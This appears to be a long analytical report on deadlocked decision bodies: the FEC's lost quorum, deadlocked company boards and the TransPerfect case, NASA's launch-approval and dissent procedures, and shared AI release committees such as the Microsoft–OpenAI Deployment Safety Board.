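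The commission's current period without a quorum began on 1 May 2025. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, records the departures. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January to work for Vice President Vance. President Trump then removed Weintraub, who disputes his power to do so. Allen Dickerson's resignation at the end of April left three commissioners. Trey Trainor, another Republican, left in October, and the remaining two commissioners are Democrats.

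According to Broussard's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), staff still publish campaigns' financial reports, accept complaints and prepare recommendations. But the commission has not closed an enforcement case or imposed a new penalty since May 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reports that it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the twelve months before that. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the FEC to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information. Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, replied that the commission could not proceed.

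CBS News put the backlog at 307 enforcement cases in October, double the figure a year earlier. Broussard had counted 195 "pending enforcement matters" in the spring, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). The two figures probably cover different stages of the process. The five-year limit is approaching in 95 cases, according to an internal report described in UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. Many of the accused may therefore escape a penalty without a vote.

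As of 2 December 2026 the FEC still had no quorum. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, but the Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing until 17 November. It approved them on 1 December in a party-line vote. In *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, Greenwood (2026) expects the full Senate to confirm them before Democrats take control in January.

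Confirmation would restore the quorum but leave the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans, so every major action would need all four votes. One commissioner could block any of the urgent cases just by waiting for the time limit to pass.

The accused may be worse off in one respect without a quorum than after a 3–3 split. After a split, the commission can close the file and defend its decision in court. Without a quorum, it can't dismiss a complaint, and Broussard says it can't litigate most cases either. A complainant can therefore sue over the delay and may end up suing the accused directly. Lee Goodman, a former Republican chair, told NOTUS that these extra lawsuits were the greatest disadvantage of lacking a quorum. He thought Republicans might suffer most because watchdog groups complain about them more often, but the FEC does not publish the complaints needed to confirm this.

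### Proposals for reform

The most common proposal is an odd number of commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* says Congress has occasionally considered changing the number to reduce deadlocks, and cites a 2015 bill. The For the People Act, which passed the House in 2019 and 2021 but not the Senate, would have created a five-member commission with no more than two members from either party. If the Democrats and Republicans split 2–2, the fifth member would decide. The parties would therefore fight over who chose that member, and a President who could appoint a loyal "independent" would control enforcement.

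The same bill would have let the President choose the chair and given the chair more power over the agency's staff and budget. These powers would help the chair run the agency but would not break a tie. Giving the chair a casting vote would, but if the chair kept rotating between the parties, the result of a disputed case could depend on the year it came up. Commissioners would then have a reason to hurry some cases and delay others. A permanent chair chosen by the President would avoid that problem but give one party the majority that Congress wanted to prevent.

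Under another part of the bill, an investigation recommended by the FEC's senior lawyer would have gone ahead unless a majority of commissioners voted to stop it. On the present commission, a 3–3 split would then lead to an investigation. This seems to me the most promising of these ideas, because an investigation is not a punishment. The FEC cannot impose most penalties itself, so the accused would still have to agree to one or lose in court. But an investigation is expensive and can damage a campaign even if it finds nothing, and the choice of senior lawyer would become much more political.

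None of these changes would prevent a President or the Senate from leaving seats empty. At the FEC, the President took nine months to nominate anyone, and the Senate took nine more to hold a hearing. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working for a similar reason, although in that case one WTO member blocked the appointments.

Presidents may also be able to empty more FEC seats. In 2026 the Supreme Court widened the President's power to remove officials, and within days Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, a separate bipartisan body that advises states on running elections. A White House official cited the ruling as authority for the dismissals, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. The FEC's limit of three members per party prevents a President from filling it with allies but does not guarantee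 the other party any seats.

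## Company boards and joint ventures that deadlock

When two people or companies each own half of a business, they often take the same number of seats on its board, so their directors can split evenly, as the FEC's commissioners can. Unlike the commissioners, the owners can end a dispute by selling. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a court can make them sell even if one of them objects.

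### How boards decide and when they stall

A board of directors normally decides by majority vote. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors at a meeting can act for the company if there is a quorum. Directors often agree informally beforehand, so the vote may be a formality. They can also act without meeting, but only if every director consents in writing. A director who refuses to sign can therefore force a meeting, where the others can still outvote her.

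An odd number of directors usually prevents deadlock, the law firm Morris James notes, while an even number can split evenly. That happened on the six-member board in Kleinberg v. Aharon, whose company was close to collapse. According to *Chancery Appoints Section 226(a) Custodian* (2017), the judge concluded that only a custodian, an outsider the court appoints to exercise some of the company's powers, could resolve the deadlock.

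A board of five can also deadlock if the owners have agreed that some decisions need unanimous consent. In a joint venture, a business that two or more companies own together, these decisions often include the budget, large loans and the sale of the business. A company with 10% of the shares may then have the same power to veto a large loan as one with 60%.

Shareholders can end a tie among directors by replacing them. The deadlock becomes serious when the shareholders are evenly split too.

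*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites surveys in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues in the boardroom, and 30% had encountered a dispute that threatened the company's survival. These figures count directors rather than boards, and one director may have served on several boards over decades, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical board deadlocks.

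Donaldson and colleagues built a mathematical model of a board that votes by majority. In the model, the board can keep a chief executive even though every director thinks an available replacement would be better. A made-up example with three directors shows how this can happen.

The current chief executive is worth 1 a year to each of the three directors. A compromise candidate, available only now, is worth 3 to each. Each director also has a favourite, who is worth 14 to her and 2 to each of the others. Next year one of the favourites, chosen at random, will become available.

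If the board hires the compromise candidate, each director gets 3 this year and 3 next year, a total of 6. The candidate stays for the second year because two directors would reject any favourite worth only 2 to them. If the board keeps the current chief executive, each director gets 1 this year. Next year the board will accept whichever favourite turns up, since 2 is better than 1. Each director then has a one-in-three chance of 14 and a two-in-three chance of 2, an average of 6. Waiting is therefore worth 7, so all three vote against the compromise candidate. If each favourite were worth only 8 to her supporter, waiting would be worth 5, and they would hire the compromise candidate.

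Donaldson and colleagues think this resembles Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017. The company went several months without one, and press reports suggested that a former chief executive on the board wanted a weak successor who would be easy to replace. But Uber's board had eight members, so an ordinary even split might also explain the delay.

An official reviewing AI models could reason in the same way. She might vote against a sensible set of release conditions because, if they passed, her colleagues would be content with them and never adopt the stricter ones she hopes for. She would have the same motive under majority voting.

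### TransPerfect's two directors

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992, while they were living together at business school. They got engaged in 1996 and Elting ended the relationship in 1997, but the business kept growing. In 2014 it had revenue of $471 million, net income of about $80 million and no debt.

Elting owned 50% of the shares, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. Shawe treated his mother's share as his own, so in practice each founder had half. The bylaws provided for three directors, but Elting and Shawe held two seats and never filled the third. In 2012 their accountant drafted an agreement with terms for one to buy out the other, but they never signed it.

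In *In re Shawe & Elting LLC*, the trial judge, Bouchard (2015), described how each founder blocked things the other wanted in order to get something in return, which Shawe called "mutual hostaging". When Elting questioned his plan for a small office in Montpellier, France, in October 2012, Shawe threatened to freeze the company's accounts and shut it down over what he called a $20,000 decision, and she gave way. The next month Elting wanted the company to pay its owners $10 million. When Shawe refused, she turned down an acquisition, then gave him two minutes to agree to a payment, threatening otherwise to end an important patent case by not paying the lawyers.

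Both were pure hold-outs, because they often had no objection to what they were blocking. Elting wrote that she liked the acquisition, and Shawe told the accountant that he was fine with paying the owners. According to Shawe, the founders had once needed to agree only on major decisions, but around the end of 2012 Elting began to insist that both approve routine ones. Each extra veto gave them something else to trade, and Bouchard found that the change led to more hostaging.

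Shawe also secretly read Elting's emails, including thousands between her and her lawyers, and had her post intercepted. Bouchard found fault with both founders but considered Elting's distrust justified.

Elting went to court in May 2014. That December the court refused to appoint a temporary custodian, although both the board and the shareholders were deadlocked (*Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014). After a six-day trial, Bouchard appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate lawyer, to mediate. The founders still could not agree, and in August 2015 Bouchard ordered Pincus to sell the company.

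### Delaware's test for deadlock

Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder ask the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, to appoint a custodian. There are two grounds that involve deadlock:

- **Shareholders:** some directors' terms have run out, and the shareholders disagree too deeply to elect replacements. The applicant does not have to show any harm.
- **Directors:** they are so divided that the board cannot get the votes it needs to act, the business "is suffering or is threatened with irreparable injury" as a result, and the shareholders cannot end the division.

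Even when a case meets one of these tests, the judge can decline to appoint a custodian. A custodian's job is to keep the business going rather than close it and distribute its assets, "except when the Court shall otherwise order".

TransPerfect met the first test because its shareholders formally agreed that they could not elect directors. The second was harder to meet because the company was more profitable than ever. Bouchard held that harm to morale, reputation and customer relationships could count as irreparable injury. Staff were leaving, and the founders had stopped agreeing on acquisitions, which had brought in at least 16.5% of annual revenue.

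A 2018 law-review article, also titled *Shawe v. Elting*, argues that the courts interpreted irreparable harm too broadly. The criticism has some merit, because almost any long feud between directors will hurt morale. But a narrower interpretation would probably not have changed the result, since the first test does not require harm.

Shawe argued that Elting had manufactured the deadlocks to force a sale. Any remedy for deadlock gives a member who wants that remedy a reason to refuse to agree. Bouchard found that Elting had sometimes acted improperly to get bought out, but that the founders' main disagreements were genuine. He distinguished her from a director who refuses to consider anything until the court intervenes.

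### The objection to a forced sale

Bouchard considered three options. If he did nothing, Elting could leave only by finding a buyer willing to become Shawe's partner. He could appoint a third director to break ties, but because the founders were fairly young, the court might have to supervise the company for decades. That left a sale, which he called a last resort.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order on 13 February 2017. Seitz (2017) wrote for the majority in *Shawe v. Elting* that the exception in section 226 plainly allowed a sale. He added that Shawe had waived his argument against this reading by not raising it at trial.

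Justice Valihura dissented. She accepted that the court could appoint a custodian, but not that the custodian could sell people's shares without their consent. She argued that shares are personal property, and that Delaware law is explicit when it allows them to be taken from an unwilling owner, as in a merger. Section 226 mentions closing a business and distributing its assets, which she considered very different from auctioning a thriving one. The parties had found no earlier case in which a court had used the section to order a sale over a shareholder's objection.

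She also thought Bouchard should have tried a third director first, especially since the bylaws already provided for one. In an earlier case, Miller v. Miller, the court had appointed a custodian for two years to break ties between two equal owners and had told him not to sell the company's assets. Seitz replied that a permanent monitor would be expensive and intrusive, and that Bouchard was in the best position to judge whether anything short of a sale would work.

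The dissent seems stronger on this second point, because a tie-breaker with a fixed term is easier to reverse than a sale. TransPerfect had a tie-breaker for more than two years anyway, because Bouchard made Pincus a third director until the sale, with a vote on any significant matter that divided the founders.

### The auction

Pincus recommended an auction in which the founders could bid, alone or with outside partners, against independent buyers. His advisers approached about 97 firms, and 16 bidders made initial offers. Three remained by November 2017: Shawe, the private equity firm Blackstone (with Elting as its partner), and H.I.G., which owned TransPerfect's main competitor. The table gives their offers for the whole company.

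| Offer | Headline value | Owners' proceeds after tax, deductions and money held back |
|---|---|---|
| H.I.G. | $925 million | $554 million |
| Blackstone | $740 million | $218 million |
| Shawe, 15 November | $710 million | $534 million |
| Shawe, agreed price | $770 million | $575 million |

Pincus negotiated with Shawe, who seemed likely to pay the most with the fewest conditions and to keep nearly all the staff. Shawe agreed to buy Elting's half for $385 million. Three days later H.I.G. made a new offer that would have given Elting about $7.5 million more after tax, but the agreement with Shawe barred further talks.

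Elting, who had asked for the sale, now opposed it. Bouchard approved it anyway (*In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in May 2018 (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018). The process had taken four years. In March 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery was still hearing objections to Pincus's fees (*In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2021).

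Pincus believed that Shawe's many lawsuits had kept some bidders away and led others to lower their offers or hold money back. Blackstone wanted to withhold $200 million until both founders promised not to compete with the company, and Shawe had made clear he would never promise that. Elting claimed that Shawe's conduct had cut the price by more than $200 million. Bouchard rejected her objections and thought the result highly favourable to her. Even so, the open auction gave an advantage to the owner who was more willing to sue and who could do the business more harm as a competitor.

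### Clauses that joint ventures use

Delaware has a separate provision, section 273, for joint ventures with two equal shareholders. If they cannot agree whether to end the venture, either can ask the court to dissolve it, unless their contract says otherwise. TransPerfect fell outside this provision only because Shawe's mother held one share. Most companies prefer not to rely on a court, so they write their own deadlock procedure into the contract.

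Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each own half of a battery factory and appoint two directors. Alder's directors want to build a second factory, but Birch's do not.

The directors usually start by escalating the question to the chief executives of Alder and Birch, who have perhaps 30 days to settle it. The chief executives can offer concessions that the directors can't, such as a better price on an unrelated supply contract. They are also busy and dislike receiving minor disputes, which discourages directors from creating them. Escalation achieves little if Birch's directors are voting no because their chief executive told them to.

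Another clause gives the chair a casting vote and rotates the chair between the owners annually. This guarantees a decision, but it rewards good timing, as a rotating casting vote would at the FEC. If Birch holds the chair until December, Alder can wait and approve the factory in January. Taking turns works tolerably for annual budgets, where each side will win some years, but badly for a factory, because Birch cannot reverse the decision once the factory is built.

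The owners can instead appoint an independent fifth director, whose vote is decisive only when the other four deadlock. Alder and Birch must first agree on whom to appoint, which TransPerfect's founders never managed to do. If both owners must also agree to reappoint her, she may try to keep them both happy by siding with each in turn rather than judging each question separately.

In expert determination, the owners send a narrow question to a specialist and agree in advance to accept the answer. An engineer could decide whether the existing factory has reached its promised output, or an accountant could value the stock. The method works when the question has an answer a competent outsider can find. An engineer can say how many batteries a second factory would produce, but not whether Birch should risk money on it.

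### One owner names the price

If everything else fails, many contracts let one owner buy the other out. In a "Texas shoot-out", one owner names a price for a half share and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Bouchard asked Pincus to consider this method for TransPerfect.

Suppose the whole battery business is worth $100 million to Alder and $120 million to Birch, which has better uses for the batteries. If Alder names a price of $50 million for a half share, it does equally well whether it buys or sells. Birch will choose to buy, because it values that half share at $60 million. The business goes to the owner who values it more, and neither side loses.

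Now suppose that Birch can raise only $30 million. Alder can name a price of $31 million, and Birch has to sell. Alder gains $19 million because it values Birch's half share at $50 million, while Birch loses $29 million because it values that share at $60 million. The business also ends up with the owner who values it less.

The low offer is also a risk for Alder, because if Birch finds a lender, it will buy Alder's half for $31 million and Alder will lose $19 million. With these numbers, the offer is worth making if Alder thinks Birch has less than a 50% chance of raising the money. A contract can protect the poorer owner by giving them several months to raise funds, or by having an independent valuer set a minimum price. Letting outside investors join the bidding, as Pincus did, has a similar effect.

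The clause also affects negotiations in which neither side invokes it. If Birch knows that Alder can force it out cheaply, it has good reason to give way over the second factory.

### Disputes that money cannot settle

Buy-outs, auctions and dissolution all end a deadlock by separating the owners and paying them for what they give up. This can be a fair way to settle a dispute over profits, because the money goes to the people who would otherwise lose.

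Suppose instead that Alder and Birch own an AI developer, and Birch opposes releasing a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Alder buys Birch's half at a fair price and releases the model. The sale compensates Birch, but it doesn't reduce the danger to everyone else, and it removes the owner who objected. The shoot-out in effect lets the richer owner decide whether the model is safe enough. On a committee of officials, Erin has no share to sell, and if her agency left the committee, the public would still be exposed to the model.

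Section 226 has a similar limit. Under its deadlock provisions for ordinary companies, only a shareholder can apply, and only injury to the business counts. A director who blocked a profitable but dangerous release might therefore look like the cause of the injury. If the company is a charity without shareholders, a public official at least learns of the dispute, because the applicant must send Delaware's attorney general a copy of the application within a week, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*.

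Escalation, a casting vote, an independent member and expert determination all work without anyone having to set a price or leave, so they could help companies that share a release decision, as Microsoft and OpenAI did through a joint safety board. They could also help a committee of officials. An expert could determine whether a model had given usable weapons instructions in more than 1% of trials of an agreed test, but not whether 1% was an acceptable rate, so someone would still need the authority to decide that. Bouchard rejected a permanent tie-breaker because a court would have had to oversee a private company for decades. That objection is much weaker in government, where ministers already settle disputes between officials.

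## NASA's decisions to launch

Before NASA launches people into space, many specialists must judge whether a system that none of them fully understands is safe enough. They work to a schedule, and a launch cannot be undone. Publishing an AI model's weights is similar. In 1986 NASA's managers persuaded an objecting contractor to agree to a launch, and seven astronauts died. In 2006 the head of NASA overruled two senior officials who had objected in writing, and the shuttle returned safely. Two launches can't prove whether it is safer to require agreement or to let one official overrule objections, but they show how each method affects what the people in charge know.

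### The readiness review and the poll

A flight readiness review is a meeting at which managers and engineers consider whether a mission is ready to fly. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described NASA's review at the time as the last of several steps. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. NASA's project managers and then the manager of the whole shuttle programme reviewed these certificates. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the flight readiness review itself about two weeks before launch. From 48 hours before launch, a mission management team dealt with anything new, such as bad weather.

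At the end of a review, the chair polls the members, who each answer "go" or "no-go". Their answers are advice, although the poll resembles a unanimity vote. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), Michael Griffin, then NASA's Administrator (its head), said that his specialists had a duty to tell him exactly what they thought and that he had a duty to decide.

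NASA still uses the poll. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the review for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, ended in a "go" on 12 March 2026. The mission's management chair told reporters that a senior official asked for disagreements during the meeting, and that the group then sat quietly for a while to give people time to raise them (KWBU, 2026).

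A pause like this helps only the people in the meeting. AccuWeather reported that the former astronaut Charles Camarda had spent months warning NASA's leaders about the spacecraft's heat shield. After the flight, NASA (2026) found that the shield had performed much as ground tests predicted, but one safe return is weak evidence that Camarda had overestimated the risk.

### How Thiokol's objection disappeared

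On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch of the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Cold rubber is stiffer, so a ring might seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

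In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, since 53°F was the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disputed the company's reading of the data and suggested that such a limit might delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

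Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. The company asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager present then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

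Early the next morning, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold but that the matter was settled. He understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. The officials who approved the launch heard nothing about the dispute. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. An O-ring joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight.

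NASA's managers needed Thiokol's agreement, so anyone who wanted to launch had to get the company to change its answer. Once it did, no formal disagreement remained to pass up to a higher official. Mulloy told the commission that he had not reported the argument because his level of management had resolved it. If he had been allowed to proceed over Thiokol's objection as long as he sent it to his superiors with his reasons, they would at least have seen it.

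Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

A defender of consensus could reply that the wrong people had the veto. If Boisjoly had held it, the launch would probably not have gone ahead that morning. But it belonged to his employer, whose managers could use it or give it up without his consent. The same could happen on a release committee if an agency's testers opposed a release and their superiors sent someone else to vote.

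### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, the company ended up trying to prove that the boosters would not work, and was unable to do so.

The evidence was not strong enough to prove the case for launching or the case against it. The worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had happened on the coldest flight, but there had also been a leak on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger. Tests suggested, however, that a badly damaged ring would still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that anyone who had "proved" that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

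Suppose the engineers had put the chance of disaster at 10%. That would be far too high to launch a crew, but it wouldn't prove that the launch would fail. The shuttle would stay on the ground under the rule "launch only if shown to be safe", but fly under the rule "launch unless shown to be unsafe". The burden of proof therefore works like a default outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof during a meeting, without anyone formally deciding to.

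A separate problem with ice on the launch pad shows how an unclear objection can be overlooked. Rockwell, which made the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), was worried that ice might hit it. A Rockwell vice-president testified that he had told NASA "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go" but had not asked him to stop. Under a consensus rule, that answer did not count as an objection, although it would have prevented the launch if the rule had required unanimity.

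The commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous, but still questioned the decision to launch in those conditions. The ice did not cause the accident. If a reviewer writes that tests "could not rule out" a dangerous ability in an AI model, a committee faces the same ambiguity unless it has a rule for whether to count that as a yes or a no.

### Two written objections in 2006

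In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in its wing. The shuttle disintegrated as it re-entered the atmosphere. NASA removed the part of the tank that had shed the foam, but in 2006 engineers were still worried about the ice-frost ramps, which were pieces of foam covering metal brackets on the tank.

Before the STS-121 mission, NASA classified the ramps as a "probable/catastrophic" risk, meaning that they would probably destroy a shuttle within about 100 flights. STS-121 was the first shuttle flight with a risk formally classified as unacceptable, according to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006). NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a combined group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also judged the risk unacceptable.

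After a two-day review in June, every board member voted "go" except Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer. Both crossed out the words on the official certificate that said they concurred with proceeding. O'Connor wrote, "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk" (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Both added that they did not intend to appeal. They could accept the launch because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station.

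Griffin decided to launch and explained why at a press conference. He thought engineers had overstated the risk, because shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps and the ramps had never destroyed one. The crew could shelter on the station for about 82 days, and NASA expected to have a rescue shuttle ready well before then. He also said that the schedule mattered. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and waiting for a new design might force NASA to squeeze as many as six flights into the final year, when the pressure to launch would be worse. He said he would move to end the programme if NASA lost another shuttle.

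Griffin gave his reasons, so outsiders can check them. His argument from past flights is weaker than it sounds. If the ramps had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about a one-in-three chance of flying 114 times without such a loss. Over 100 flights, the same 1% risk gives a 63% chance of losing at least one shuttle, which fits the engineers' word "probable". The flight record was therefore compatible with their classification, though it made a much higher risk unlikely.

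The rescue plan also had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have the same type of foam ramps. O'Connor accepted that launching it would be a difficult decision. Still, the station made a real difference to the crew's chances of survival, as both Griffin and the dissenters agreed.

Griffin rejected a consensus rule. He said that if NASA flew only when everybody felt that it should, it would not need an Administrator. In that case, he said, "We just make sure that no one is unhappy." Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

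Under a consensus rule, O'Connor might not have objected. He told reporters that the ramps were "just barely" in the unacceptable category and that he had voted "no-go" to make sure the decision went to the top. If his vote alone could have grounded the shuttle, he would have faced much more pressure to change it, and might have chosen to do so. The certificate might then have shown no disagreement. Scolese, who wanted NASA to fix the ramps first, might instead have kept his objection and stopped the launch. An objection that cannot block a decision is therefore easier to make and gives the decider more information, but it offers less protection if the decider is wrong.

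### NASA's formal dissent procedure

After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended an engineering authority that would be independent of the programmes it checked. NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and health. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain how a member of staff at the agency's Goddard centre can use them to challenge a decision:

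1. The dissenter notifies the relevant technical authority, and both sides agree on a description of the disagreement.
2. Each side sets out the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them.
3. They identify the specific points in dispute, and a manager decides.
4. If they still disagree, the dissenter can take the issue to successively higher levels, as far as the Administrator.

Anyone can use NASA's formal dissent procedure, whatever their seniority, and NASA forbids retribution. A junior engineer can begin alone, whereas an agency appealing against an export licence needs a senior official's signature. But the engineer can only appeal a decision, not veto it, and so can lose at every level.

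The procedure also discourages endless argument. Hyde and colleagues warn about "churn", such as when people keep fighting a decision without filing a dissent, or delay one by threatening to file. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier guide, gave staff three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal objection. The middle option suits someone like O'Connor, who thinks that a decision is wrong but that the right person made it.

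One weakness is that NASA expects the dissenter to bring a well-supported, data-driven argument. This is sensible for most disputes because it filters out vague complaints, but Boisjoly did not have the data, and he had been trying to get some of it for months. A procedure for irreversible decisions probably needs to treat "we haven't tested this" as a sufficient objection.

### The argument over Starliner

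In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the two astronauts should return to Earth in Starliner. Boeing thought they could do so safely.

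On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, and if its backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

NASA therefore made the cautious choice, and Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that its outside safety panel at first commended its handling of the mission. NASA's own investigators, who later interviewed 66 people from engineers to senior managers, were much more critical of how it made that choice. Technical teams said they had too little time to analyse the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return.

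The Space Review also describes shouting, and says the optimism of some NASA and Boeing managers struck some colleagues as lobbying. One person said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 38 years earlier.

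Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said NASA could either assume that Starliner was safe for the crew's return or plan to use another spacecraft until engineers understood the failures. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, he said many staff believed their only goal was to find a way to bring the crew back on Starliner. The panel also found that for too long it was unclear who was responsible for the risk and who would decide. Formally declaring a mishap would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation, but NASA did not declare one until February 2026.

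Unlike in 1986, NASA did not need the contractor's agreement. It could listen to Boeing's case, reject it and use another spacecraft, so nobody had to make Boeing change its mind. But having a final decider does not automatically protect dissenters. The engineers still had to get through weeks of hostile meetings, and less confident people may have kept quiet.

### When the decider is under pressure too

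A single decider can also give in to schedule pressure. Blinder and Morgan's experiments on leaders did not test this, but NASA's history provides some evidence, much of which supports this concern.

After an O-ring eroded on a flight in 1985, NASA formally restricted later launches, and Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger. His signature identified who had accepted the risk, but that was little help before the accident because the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The commission found that no system forced all levels of management to consider them.

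The pressure to launch Starliner came partly from NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts, a goal that NASA admitted had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the planned launch was less than six months away, so staff spent most of those years preparing for a date that kept slipping. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, said that the leadership failures went up to his predecessor. He had a reason to blame earlier managers, but the investigators had finished their report before he released it. He also refused to set another series of target dates. In June 2026, Starliner's next flight, without a crew, still had no firm date, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1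 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

Griffin was also under schedule pressure and said so. His decision was easier to examine than Mulloy's because O'Connor and Scolese did not work for the shuttle programme and their objections became public within days. But the dissenters had nobody left to appeal to inside NASA. O'Connor explained that a dissent would normally lead to another review at a higher level. Griffin had attended the original review, so his acceptance of the risk there took the place of a second one. This saved time, but nobody reviewed the question afresh after he had decided.

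Giving the safety chief a veto would be a stronger check than a right to dissent on an Administrator who wanted to launch too soon. It would work only if the safety chief could withstand pressure to launch better than the Administrator could, and Thiokol gave up its effective veto under such pressure in half an hour. Independent funding and a job that does not depend on the launch would help in either case.

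The case for letting someone overrule an objection also depends on what can be done if the objector is right. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about launching if the crew could not have taken refuge in the space station. A developer has no such fallback once it has published a model's weights, so Griffin's reasoning gives much less support to overruling a safety objection to publishing them. Astronauts also know about the danger and accept it, unlike most of the people a dangerous model could harm.

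## Release committees inside AI companies

AI companies review their own models before release, much as NASA reviewed its own launches. Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve powerful models before either company released them. At least once, Microsoft began testing a model with the public before the board had reviewed the test. Both companies now leave the final decision to executives, although a committee of OpenAI's directors can delay a release. No public account seems to show any of these bodies stopping a release that a company's leaders wanted.

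### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so a flaw in one model can reach the public through either company. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's review process in 2021, well before any law required one.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff then documented for the companies' joint board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes outside evaluations. Several frontier models went through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft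 also later ran its own review of the finished product, which might have filters that the bare model lacked.

OpenAI told the same summit that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. Microsoft therefore needed the board's approval before adding such a model to its Bing search engine, and OpenAI needed it before adding one to ChatGPT.

Neither statement lists the board's members or its voting rule, and the companies do not seem to have published either since. It is unclear who would have settled a disagreement. With equal seats and a majority rule, each company's members could have blocked the other company's releases by voting together, as each party's commissioners can block action at the FEC. With one extra seat, a company could have approved its own releases and blocked its partner's. The word "approves" suggests that the default outcome was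 no release.

One advantage of a shared board is that a reviewer from Microsoft has less reason than one from OpenAI to care about OpenAI's launch date. But the two companies sell to some of the same customers, and their agreement allowed both to sell OpenAI's technology independently, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Either company could therefore have used a veto to delay a competing product, though there is no public sign that either did.

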